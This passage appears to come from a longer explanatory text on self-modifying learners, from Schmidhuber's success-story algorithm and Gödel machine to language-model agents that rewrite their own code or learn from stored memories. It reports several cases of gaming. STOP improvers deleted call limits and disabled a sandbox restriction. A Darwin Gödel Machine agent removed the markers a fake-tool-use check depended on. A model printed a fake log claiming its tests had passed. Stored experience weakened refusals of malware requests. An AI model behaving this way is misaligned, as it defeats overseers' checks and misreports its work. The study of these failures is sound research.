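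By 1997 this test had become the success-story algorithm, or SSA. Only the learner's policy can change. In one version, the policy is a table that gives the probability of choosing each possible instruction for each cell in a row of program cells. Some instructions do arithmetic or jump back to the start. Another, called IncProb, raises one of the probabilities in the table by 15% and rescales the others in that cell. IncProb has its own probabilities in the table, so the policy can change how often and in which places it changes itself. Schmidhuber and his colleagues therefore needed no separate program for "learning to learn".

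The algorithm works as follows:

1. The learner chooses and runs instructions according to its current probabilities.
2. Before an instruction changes any probabilities, the learner saves the old values on a stack, a pile from which it can remove only the top item.
3. At a checkpoint, the learner calculates its reward per unit of time since the latest surviving checkpoint, and since the surviving checkpoint before that (or since the start of its life, if there is none).
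4. If the more recent rate is higher, the learner keeps its changes and adds a tag to the stack with the current time and its total reward so far.
5. If the more recent rate is not higher, the learner restores the probabilities it had at the latest surviving checkpoint, removes that checkpoint's tag, and repeats the comparison with the tags that remain.

If the learner runs out of tags, it simply stores a new one and carries on. Let *R*(*t*) be the total reward up to time *t*, and let *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t<sub>V</sub>* be the times of the surviving checkpoints. After each round of comparisons, the following holds:

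$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_V)}{t-t_V}$$

The leftmost term is the average over the learner's whole life, and each term to the right covers a shorter and more recent period. The learner only needs to compare the latest pair because the earlier comparisons already held when it stored the latest tag. If reward has come faster since then, those comparisons still hold.

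### A run with three changes

Suppose a learner makes three changes, A, B and C, each just after a checkpoint. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

| Time of checkpoint | Total reward so far | Next change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | A |
| 200 | 30 | B |
| 300 | 60 | C |
| 400 | 80 | |

At time 200, the learner has earned 20 in the 100 steps since A, a rate of 0.20. Its lifetime average is 30/200, or 0.15, so it keeps A. At time 300, the rate since B is 0.30 and the rate since A is 50/200, or 0.25, so the learner keeps both.

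At time 400, the rate since C is 0.20 and the rate since B is 50/200, or 0.25. C fails, and the learner restores the probabilities it had at time 300. It then compares the rate since B, 0.25, with the rate since A, which is 70/300, or about 0.23. B survives, and the surviving record satisfies the inequality:

$$\frac{80}{400} = 0.20 \;<\; \frac{70}{300} \approx 0.23 \;<\; \frac{50}{200} = 0.25$$

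Suppose C had been much worse, so that total reward at time 400 was only 65. The rate since C would be 0.05 and the rate since B would be 35/200 = 0.175, so the learner would again undo C. But the rate since A would be 55/300, or about 0.183, which is higher than the rate since B. The learner would therefore undo B as well, even though B had raised the rate from 0.20 to 0.30 before C. It would keep A, because the rate since A would still be higher than the lifetime average of about 0.163. A bad change can thus cause the learner to undo an earlier good one, because the rate since B includes the time when C was in force.

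The algorithm makes the same assumption when things go well, crediting each surviving change with all the reward that came after it, including reward due to later changes. This is deliberate, since an early change may be valuable mainly because it makes later ones possible. Unlike an early rule in the bucket brigade, an early change gets credit for later reward immediately.

### What happened in the experiments

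Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the self-modifying policy on five functions of increasing difficulty, from *x* + *y* to (*x* + *y* − *z*)<sup>8</sup>. The learner received a reward of 1 when its answer was within 0.0001 of the correct value, and nothing otherwise. The experimenters gradually gave it harder functions as it earned rewards faster. After about 100 million trials, it could calculate the hardest function almost perfectly. The most probable program in its table calculated *x* + *y* − *z* with two subtractions and then squared the result three times.

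The learner had changed its own probabilities about 500,000 times, but only about 200 changes remained. It used IncProb much more often early on than near the end, when it had little left to learn. The researchers estimate that random search would have needed about 10<sup>17</sup> trials to solve the hardest function. This comparison does not separate the benefit of undoing bad changes from the benefit of starting with easy functions.

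A maze experiment in the same paper isolates the effect better. The learner searched for short programs that took it from the start of a maze to a goal, and after each success it raised the probabilities of the instructions in that program. The learning method was fixed. The maze had seven goals at increasing distances. The learner had to find the nearest four in each of the first ten rounds, and the experimenters added another goal every ten rounds until it had to find all seven. They ran the learner with and without SSA, and either reset the probabilities whenever they added a goal or let the learner keep them.

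| Method | Total steps with resets | Total steps without resets |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without SSA | 1,670,000 | 1,820,000 |
| Learning with SSA | 1,050,000 | 873,000 |

Each result uses the learning rate that worked best for that method. Keeping what it had learned from earlier goals, rather than starting afresh, made the learner do worse without SSA but better with it. At the end of the runs without resets, 996 changes were in force without SSA and 63 with it. With SSA, the learner also solved all the tasks at every learning rate tried, from 0.01 to 0.95, whereas without SSA or resets only small rates worked.

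The researchers attribute the largest gain to the step from goal 5 to goal 6. After the learner found goal 5, its probabilities strongly favored the shortest program that reached it. That program ended with a walking instruction, but goal 6 needed a jump in the same place. The continued search for goal 6 without reward lowered the average reward since the recent changes, so SSA undid some of them. Jumps became more likely again, and the learner found goal 6 sooner.

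### What a reward test catches and misses

The maze results show that SSA catches changes that help with one task and hurt with the next. It would also catch some credit capture. Suppose SSA had governed Eurisko, with victories in simulated Traveller battles as the reward. H59 would have used computing time without winning any battles, so it would not have increased the rate of reward. If nothing else had changed, SSA would have removed it at the next checkpoint, however high its Worth. But SSA keeps or removes all changes between two checkpoints as a group. If H59 had arrived along with a good rule about armor, the gain from that rule could have led SSA to keep both. Eurisko's work in mathematics also had no outside reward, so SSA would have had to use the program's own ratings.

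The learner in these experiments could not write to its reward total, the stack or the code that compared the reward rates. In the 1994 report, Schmidhuber calls the code that undoes changes "unmodifiable". This evaluator is protected from the learner, but it counts all reward, however the learner obtained it. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a point whenever its camera shows a clean floor, and a change to its policy makes it cover the lens with a picture of one. Its reward rate rises from 0.3 to 1 point per step, so the change passes the test. If a later change made the robot uncover the lens, the rate would fall and SSA would undo that change, so the fault would persist through further self-modification.

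Luck can also make the test give the wrong result, because the learner cannot return to time 200 and see what would have happened without B. If the task became easier at time 200 for some unrelated reason, the learner would credit a useless B and keep it for as long as the easy period lasted. If the task became harder, the learner might undo useful changes. Schmidhuber and colleagues explicitly assume that a change followed by faster reward is useful until later evidence counts against it. They also acknowledge that if reward keeps falling whatever the learner does, SSA can succeed only trivially, by keeping no changes.

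Checkpoint timing is another weak point, because reward may arrive long after the action that earned it and no fixed interval suits every task. The researchers therefore added an instruction, EndSelfMod, that ends a burst of changes and can set how many non-zero rewards must arrive before the next checkpoint. They note that this allows a policy to delay its own evaluation temporarily. In the function experiment they fixed the number at five. Even then, a change that stopped all reward would go untested, because the count would not reach five. The learner could recover only by chance, which remained possible because no instruction's probability could fall below 0.001.

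### A proof before every rewrite

SSA can detect a bad change only after the change has been in use. Schmidhuber writes that its self-modifications were based on growing statistical evidence, with no guarantee that they were optimal, and that this motivated the Gödel machine. He named the machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements about their own provability.

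*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts that run side by side. One part works on the task, using any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs that a change to the program would improve it. The program can rewrite either part, but only after finding such a proof.

The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe how each hardware instruction changes the computer's memory, what the program's initial code is, what its builders know about the environment, and which inputs count as reward. A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, much as some programs can print their own text. The axioms also define a utility function, which expresses the goal. A typical one is the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life at time *T*:

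$$u(s, \mathit{Env}) = \mathbb{E}_\mu \left[ \sum_{\tau = \mathit{now}}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, \mathit{Env} \right]$$

Here *s* is the state of the machine, including its software, *Env* is the state of the environment, and *r*(τ) is the reward at time τ. μ is the set of probabilities that govern the environment. The machine may lack their exact values, but its axioms specify which possibilities it has to consider.

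The searcher looks for a candidate rewrite together with a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. It says that running the rewrite at a particular time *t*<sub>1</sub> has higher utility than leaving the program as it is:

$$u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (\mathit{switchbit}=1),\, \mathit{Env}(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (\mathit{switchbit}=0),\, \mathit{Env}(t_1)\big]$$

The switchbit is a single bit in memory. The left side gives the utility if the bit is 1, which runs the rewrite, and the right side gives the utility if the bit is 0, which continues the search. The symbol ⊕ means "the same state with this bit set as shown". The theorem refers to a time slightly in the future because checking the proof and starting the rewrite take time. If that time has already passed, the machine does not switch.

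The initial Gödel machine rules out false entries like H59's. A program that searches for proofs can add a line only by invoking an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording part of the machine's memory that it has just read. It cannot write "this rewrite is useful" into the proof directly, and it can set the switchbit only through an instruction that checks for a target theorem.

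### What the optimality theorem says

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes in this way is "globally optimal", assuming that the utility function can be written in formal terms and the axioms are consistent. He uses "globally optimal" to mean that running the rewrite now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative later.

The proof uses the fact that a machine that does not switch keeps searching and may find a better rewrite. The right side of the target theorem therefore already includes the value of everything the machine might find by waiting. To prove that switching is better, the machine has to show that switching now is worth more than continuing to search.

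For example, suppose a machine has 1,000,000 steps left and earns 0.1 points per step. It finds a rewrite that takes 5,000 steps to install, doubles its earnings and deletes the proof searcher. The rewrite would earn 995,000 × 0.2, or 199,000 points, against 100,000 if the machine never changed. But suppose that searching for another 10,000 steps would turn up a rewrite that triples the machine's original earnings and also takes 5,000 steps to install. Waiting would then earn 1,000 points during the search and 985,000 × 0.3, or 295,500, afterwards, so the target theorem for the first rewrite is false. A version of the first rewrite that kept the searcher might still be worth running at once, because the machine could make the better change later.

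The proof has to cover the reward over the rest of the machine's life, including the effects of any later rewrites that the first one makes possible. This requirement also addresses the worry that a good first rewrite might lead to harmful ones.

A proof can also justify an investment that a reward test would reject. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a 100-year life that spends the first 10 years building faster hardware. If it would otherwise earn 1 point a year, and the new hardware lets it earn 1.2 a year for the remaining 90, it ends with 108 points instead of 100. Under SSA, the learner could abandon the project at a checkpoint in year five, because it would have earned no reward since the project began.

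The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will find the best possible program, or that it will ever change at all. Assuming that the axioms are consistent also does not ensure that a rewrite is an improvement, because consistent axioms can be false. If the axioms include the false claim that a robot's brakes always work, the machine could correctly derive that driving faster is better and then crash. Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic machine would treat even its own hardware as unreliable and prove only that statements hold with a certain probability. This helps with known risks, but the probabilities also come from axioms, which may be false.

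### Whether the machine keeps its goal

The Gödel machine directly guards against standard drift by allowing a rewrite of its utility function only if it can prove that the rewrite is better according to the current one. Schmidhuber argues that it would therefore not switch to a "bogus" function that merely promises huge rewards. A machine that valued completed deliveries, for example, would gain nothing by redefining its score as a billion points if it then stopped making deliveries. It might still replace slow scoring code with faster code that always gives the same result.

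Schmidhuber's design has no equivalent of Eurisko's protected meta-level. All of the software is open to change, so the requirement of proof is the only protection, and the machine can remove even that. Schmidhuber considers an environment in which the best strategy is to repeat a single action that activates a "pleasure center" as quickly as possible. The machine may then delete its proof searcher and most of its other software, since they only take up time. He calls such environments uninteresting, but the example shows that the machine preserves only the goal in its axioms.

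The cleaning robot's problem therefore remains. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The builders might intend those bits to signal a finished task, but the axiom refers only to the bits. If the machine could prove that covering a sensor would set both bits more often than doing the task, the target theorem would justify a rewrite that covers the sensor. That rewrite would be optimal for the utility function as written, and the machine's goal would not have drifted, because the builders specified the wrong goal at the start.

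Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version of the target theorem, which replaces "greater than" with "at least as great as". The machine can then make any change that it can prove will not lower expected reward, which is often easier than proving an improvement. But the current utility function gives no basis for choosing between changes of equal value. If the axioms wrongly rule out some situation, the machine could change its behavior there in any way, since the change would have no effect on expected reward.

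### Why nobody has built a full Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's 2020 overview describes experiments with self-modifying policies, but for the Gödel machine it gives only the theory. The cost of finding proofs is one reason. The initial searcher tries many short programs that generate proofs and gives each one a share of time in proportion to its probability. If a successful program *w* needs *f* steps and has probability *P*(*w*), the search takes on the order of

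$$\frac{f}{P(w)}$$

steps. Schmidhuber calls this optimal in order of complexity, because *P*(*w*) does not change as the problem gets harder. But it can be extremely small. In a language with 50 equally likely instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions has a probability of about 10<sup>−34</sup>. Even if it needed only one step, a computer running 10<sup>18</sup> steps per second would take roughly 300 million years to reach it. The machine is free to speed up its searcher, but it first has to find a proof that the faster version is better.

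The proofs are also hard. A target theorem compares two whole futures, one of which includes everything the machine might discover if it kept searching. Schmidhuber points out that the machine only has to prove which future has the greater value, not calculate either value exactly. It may be easy to prove that a change that doubles a subroutine's speed is worth the short time needed to install it. Limited changes of this kind are the most plausible use of the design. Proving that a new strategy will work better in a hospital or a market would require axioms about how patients or traders behave, and nobody has a complete set of them. A machine that replaces its own proof searcher must also prove that its successor's reasoning is sound.

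Some good rewrites have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, provided that a program can list its axioms. Some of those statements may be about useful changes to the machine, and it would have to ignore those changes. Schmidhuber answers that if nobody can prove a change useful, "humans cannot do much either". But people routinely improve programs without proving that the new version is better. They try it, measure the results and restore the old version if it fails. SSA used the same method to keep about 200 useful changes out of 500,000.

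Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which generally useful theorems the builders should supply as axioms, so that the machine does not have to prove them from scratch. More recent work on self-rewriting programs has mostly avoided this question. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, is named after Schmidhuber's design but uses tests instead of a proof.

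## Language-model programs that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine is one of a group of programs that use a language model to change their own code. What happens to each change depends on how the changed program scores on a set of test tasks.

### A fixed model inside a changing program

A language model takes in text and returns text. To fix a bug in a large piece of software, it needs a surrounding program that shows it files, runs the commands it writes and feeds back the results. Programmers call this program a scaffold, and the model and scaffold together an agent. The scaffold is ordinary code, usually in Python, along with some instructions in English, so an agent that can edit code can edit its own scaffold.

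All the systems below run some version of the same loop, which picks an agent, has it edit its own code, runs the new version on the test tasks, and keeps or drops it. The model's weights do not change.

This outer loop uses no gradients, but the model inside it was trained by gradient descent on a large amount of text, including code. Any bad tendency the model learned in training is present in every version of the agent. The loop can work around the tendency with new code or instructions but cannot remove it from the weights.

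The model's changes are also very different from Eurisko's random edits, because the model can read the existing code, a description of the goal and a log of past failures before it writes anything. This makes useful changes much more common, but the model may now have information about how the loop will score them.

### An improver applied to itself

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, built around GPT-4. Its central part is an "improver", a program that takes code, a function that scores the code, and a language model, and returns better code. The first improver, which was hand-written, prompts the model for several new versions and returns the one with the highest score.

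An improver is itself a piece of code, so it can take itself as its input. It then needs a score for improvers, which Zelikman and colleagues call the meta-utility. For an improver *I*, a language model *L* and a set *D* of tasks, each with a scoring function *u* and a starting solution *s*, it is

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(u,s) \in D} u\big(I(u, s, L)\big)$$

This is the average score of the solutions after the improver has worked on them. Each round of self-improvement then runs the current improver on its own code:

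$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

The main test was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. A hidden rule labels each string by whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. A few labels are wrong, and a solution has to predict the correct labels of new strings. With GPT-4, average scores on new instances rose over the first few rounds. One improver produced after four rounds also beat the original on five other tasks without further changes. On a standard logic problem called 3SAT, for instance, it raised the score to 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for the original.

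Weaker models made the improver worse. With GPT-3.5, the average score fell, and only 12% of runs gained 3% or more. Some of these runs got stuck on an improver that returned its input unchanged by mistake. When most of the proposed changes did harm, this improver could score better than the others. Once selected, it returned itself unchanged in every later round, so the fault persisted even though no code protected it.

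The system also raised its scores by ignoring limits that Zelikman and colleagues had set on how many times an improver could call the model and the scoring function. When they did not strictly enforce these limits, most generated programs respected them at first, but the improver selected programs that ignored them because those programs did better. Rewrites often deleted the written limits, with "simplification" as the stated reason. A small fraction of the generated programs also turned off a restriction on how they could run code.

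The clearest case was an "accuracy" of over 1000% on the bit-string puzzle. The scoring code compared a list of predictions with a list of correct labels, counted the matches and divided by the number of labels. Some rewritten code returned its predictions as an array with an unexpected shape. The paper does not give the exact shapes, but a column of predictions and a row of labels would produce such a score, because Python's numerical library would compare every prediction with every label. With 24 labels it would make 576 comparisons, and if half matched by chance, the code would calculate 288/24, or 1200%.

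This works even if the predictions are bad. H59 had put false entries into records that Eurisko's scoring arithmetic handled correctly, whereas here the arithmetic itself failed on input its writers had not foreseen. An accuracy above 100% is obviously an error, but a flaw that raised the score from 70% to 85% would have looked like a real improvement.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP carries only one improver into the next round, so one bad round can spoil the rounds after it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept an archive of agents instead. Each iteration goes as follows:

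1. The outer program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The outer program tests the new agent on 10 tasks, then on more if it does well enough.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

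The archive, the choice of parents and the tests are all outside the code that the agents can change.

The rule for choosing parents favors agents that score well and have few working children. Let α<sub>*i*</sub> be the share of tasks that agent *i* solves, and *n<sub>i</sub>* the number of its children that can still edit code. The agent's weight in the draw is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n_i}$$

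and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the total. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

The second agent is the most likely to be chosen as a parent, even though the first solves more tasks, because it has not yet been used as one. The weakest agent still has a real chance of being chosen. One gap in the formula is that it counts only working children, so a high-scoring agent whose children all break keeps its full bonus and remains a likely parent.

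Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent has to fix real bugs reported in open-source Python projects so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot consists of smaller exercises in several programming languages. The first agent was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another that could only view or overwrite whole files. One descendant replaced the overwrite command with one that swaps one piece of text for another, provided that the original text occurs exactly once in the file. Many later agents built on this change. Other descendants attempted a task several times, then called a model to choose the best attempt. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

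The controls show which parts of the design mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always build on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keep only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad edit handicapped every later version, and the system gained almost nothing. The third row shows the system without its recursive part, so the agent that writes the changes never improves. That version still made about 60% of the full system's gain on both benchmarks. The remaining 40% is the evidence that the agents got better at improving agents. Consistent with this, 51.3% of the full system's new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent wrote every change.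 Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a gap of ten points is unlikely to be luck. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

The Polyglot figures in the table come from the 50 tasks that also guided the search. On the whole benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. The gain shrinks from 24 points to 16.5, which suggests that some of the improvement came from luck or from fitting those 50 tasks.

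The improvements carried over to other models better on SWE-bench than on Polyglot. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the best SWE-bench agent's model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent with the same model. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 33.0% and 23.0%. The best Polyglot agent had evolved with o3-mini, and changing its model removed nearly all of the benefit. It scored 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each a little over one point above the first agent. Zhang and colleagues take both sets of results as evidence of general improvement, but the Polyglot results give little support for this.

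The design also made it possible to cheat on the main benchmark, SWE-bench. When o1 diagnosed a failed task, its prompt included the hidden tests for that task, so it could have suggested code tailored to those tests that let the agent pass without becoming a better programmer. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this. The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark the agents had never seen. This was twice the first agent's score, which also suggests that the gains did not come from tailored code.

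### The agent that removed the markers

A side experiment on honesty about tool use produced a clear case of gaming. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes printed text that looked like a command and its result without having run anything. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which took part in the project, describes one case in which the model printed a fake log showing that all the unit tests had passed. The log became part of the agent's input, and the agent then proceeded as if its changes had passed the tests.

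Zhang and colleagues tried to use the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix fake tool use. To detect it, they had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. Only the code was supposed to produce these markers, so if they appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. An agent scored up to 1 on a task for avoiding detected fakes, and up to 2 if it also used a tool in every call to the model. Its overall score was the average over three SWE-bench tasks.

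A run of 150 iterations produced two promising agents. Agent 96 scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the record of tool calls, then tried methods such as deleting a claimed tool result from the text if no tool had run. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. In the second, it stopped writing the markers that the check looked for and recorded tool calls in a different format, although its instructions had said not to change the markers. The model could still fake a tool call, but the check could no longer detect it.

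The rise in measured honesty was therefore credit capture, and selection purely by score would have ranked agent 114 above the agent that had partly solved the problem. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-modification, but the check depended on records that the agent's own code wrote, the same weakness that H59 exploited in Eurisko. The evaluator would have been safer if code outside the agent had run the tools and kept the log.

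The code change alone does not show whether the model removed the markers in order to beat the check. A comment in the new code describes the change as "structured format instead of text markers", which is an ordinary reason for a programmer to give. But Zhang and colleagues report that such hacking happened more often when the agent could see the checking functions. This suggests that the model's edits depended on information about the score, which was never true of Eurisko's random substitutions. They give no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

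According to Sakana AI, the team caught the problem because the archive keeps a traceable record of every change. A person could compare agent 114's code with its parent's and see that the markers were gone, but still had to decide to look. The archive also kept agent 96 and the earlier versions. A perfect score after two modifications is suspicious, as was H59's rating of 999. Sakana AI writes that markers disappeared "in some cases" but does not say how many.

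Zhang and colleagues report no harmful or malicious behavior in their agents. One of their ideas for future work is a part of the system that the agents cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. Lenat's group had adopted a similar approach for Eurisko four decades earlier.

### When a good score predicts poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself, because self-improvement is also a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found that an agent's own score is a fairly weak predictor of how good its descendants will be. The correlation between score-based measures and long-term improvement was between 0.27 and 0.44, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

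An agent's benchmark score may not reflect how easily it can improve its own code. An agent might score well because of a complicated workflow that is hard to modify without breaking it. Another might have a mediocre score but a clean editing tool that makes every later change easier.

Wang and colleagues therefore judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all of its descendants. (The machine's name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades.) The quantity they would like to know is how good the best agent in the clade will be when the search ends:

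$$\mathrm{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\Big]$$

Here *C*(*a*) is the clade of agent *a* at the end of the search, *U* is an agent's true success rate on the tasks, and CMP stands for clade metaproductivity. Nobody can know this in advance, so the program estimates it from the tests so far. It adds up every test that any member of the clade has passed and divides by the number of tests that its members have taken:

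$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed in the clade}}{\text{tests passed in the clade} + \text{tests failed in the clade}}$$

Suppose two agents have each had two children, and each of the six agents has taken 60 tests:

| | Agent's own result | Children's results | Clade estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 of 60 (50%) | 10 and 10 of 60 | 50 of 180 (28%) |
| Agent B | 24 of 60 (40%) | 33 and 36 of 60 | 93 of 180 (52%) |

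Ranking agents by their own scores can favor a different agent than ranking them by the clade estimate, which pools the results of an agent and its descendants. The clade estimate had a correlation with long-term improvement of 0.78 on one benchmark and 0.63 on the other. Like Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, it gives an early change credit for the gains that come from later changes.

The program uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent to modify. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution centered near the clade's pass rate, then modifies the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wider when there have been fewer tests, because an agent with few tests may look good or bad by chance. As a result, clades with few tests are still chosen sometimes, even when their estimates are not the highest. The program decides separately whether to create a new agent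 or test an existing one further, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing.

On SWE-bench, the best agent from this search solved 56.67% of the tasks, compared with 53.33% and 50% for the best agents from two earlier methods, one of them the Darwin Gödel Machine. These percentages match 34, 32 and 30 successes out of 60, so if the test had 60 tasks, the new search's agent solved only two more than the better of the earlier agents. The reduction in computing is more convincing, since the new search used less than half as many processor hours.

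Wang and colleagues also prove that a program with access to the true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's performance counts, tests are repeatable, proofs consume no resources, and every self-modification uses one unit of a fixed budget. These strong assumptions remove most of what made the original machine impractical, and the actual program has only an estimate of CMP. The theorem gives a reason to estimate CMP, but the original machine's guarantees do not carry over to the program.

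The clade measure corrects a mistake in how parent agents are chosen, but it still relies on the benchmark to define success. If agent 114's descendants also lacked the markers because they inherited its code, they would get perfect scores too, and each score would wrongly raise the clade's estimated productivity.

### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that tells an agent what to improve, and the agents cannot change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts this step into the editable code. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which rewrites the whole program, including itself.

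The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that gets better at its task also gets better at rewriting its own code. This assumption can fail outside coding, since getting better at writing poetry does not make an agent better at rewriting its code. One reason to let a meta agent rewrite itself is that it may then improve at modifying code separately from the task. The meta agent starts with access to the code, the results of earlier evaluations and the number of iterations left.

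The researchers tested hyperagents on two tasks at once. In the first, an agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the second, it had to write reward functions that would train a simulated four-legged robot. The search used the goal of walking forward, and the final test used a new goal, which was to raise the robot's body as high as possible. These are the median results of five runs on the test tasks:

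| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, but the first meta agent writes every change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The scores of zero on paper review are misleading because the first agent's answers were in the wrong format. Part of the improvement was learning to write "accept" or "reject" where the test expected it. The lead over the hand-adapted system was also not statistically significant on either task. The table does support the conclusion that a self-editing meta agent can replace adapting the system by hand. In coding, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, about the same gain as the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

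A further experiment tested whether what the meta agents had learned would carry over to a new kind of task. The researchers took hyperagents from the paper and robot tasks, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 attempts to produce a program that could grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The initial meta agent had a median improvement of zero. The transferred ones produced much better graders, and another control showed that nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent rather than the task agent. The meta agents had added several features to themselves, including a lasting memory and a record of how each version had performed.

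This is the closest any of these systems has come to Eurisko's goal of heuristics that improve heuristics. It also means that a fault in the improvement procedure could carry over to other tasks. A bad editing tool harms the agents that inherit it, but a meta agent with the wrong criterion for progress could apply it to every new task.

Other systems have loosened the same restriction. Gödel Agent changes its own functions in memory while running, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes MetaSkill-Evolve as having a fast loop that improves skills and a slow loop that improves the skill controlling the fast loop. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that even these designs mostly confine changes to how an agent makes decisions and runs its program, and proposes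 letting more of the surrounding software evolve.

The evidence on safety has lagged behind these changes in design. Zhang and colleagues ran their hyperagents in isolated environments under human oversight and discuss what safety would mean for such systems. But their main findings are about performance and do not establish whether an editable improvement procedure makes tampering like agent 114's more or less common.

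In the main experiments, the tests, the rule for choosing parents and the model's weights stayed fixed. A hyperagent could change its own criteria for a good modification but not the tests used to score the result, which limits standard drift. The researchers note that a fully self-referential system could modify these parts as well, and they have run preliminary experiments in which the rule for choosing parents is editable. If the tests also became editable, an agent could raise its score by making them easier, without tampering with a log.

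## Agents that change through stored memories, tools and workflows

A language-model agent can change its behavior while its code and its model's weights stay the same. Many agents save a record of each task, including what they did and how well it went. When a new task arrives, a search program picks out the most relevant records and adds them to the model's input. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write this step as

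$$y = \pi_\theta\big([x; M(x)]\big)$$

Here *x* is the new task, *M*(*x*) is the set of records the search returns, and *y* is the agent's output. The function π<sub>θ</sub> is the model, with fixed weights θ. The output can still change as the store of records grows, because models tend to follow examples in their input.

An agent can also save tools, which are short programs it can rerun, and workflows, which set the order of its model calls and how it combines the answers. Eurisko's learned rules are an older parallel, but they were code that ran under exact conditions. A saved lesson is often a few sentences of English, so how widely it applies depends on how the model interprets it each time.

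### Experience that makes an agent readier to act

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. They tested four routes: retraining the model, accumulating memories, making or adopting tools, and revising workflows. Safety also fell in models that retrained themselves, but retraining changes the weights, so only the other three routes count as evidence here.

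Their first memory test used SE-Agent, a coding agent, with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. Over three rounds of work on 50 software bugs from SWE-bench, the agent saved strategies that had helped, and its success rate rose from 46% to 60%. The researchers then tested it on requests to write malicious software, with and without the saved strategies. With the strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It neither refused nor fully complied with the other 25%.

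The strategies also made the input longer, which might by itself weaken a model's safety training. Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation with agents that had stored experience only from harmless tasks. They removed the retrieved experience and added extra system instructions of the same length. These are the attack success rates on BrowserART, a safety test for web-browsing agents:

| Model | No experience | With experience | Extra instructions of equal length |
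|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

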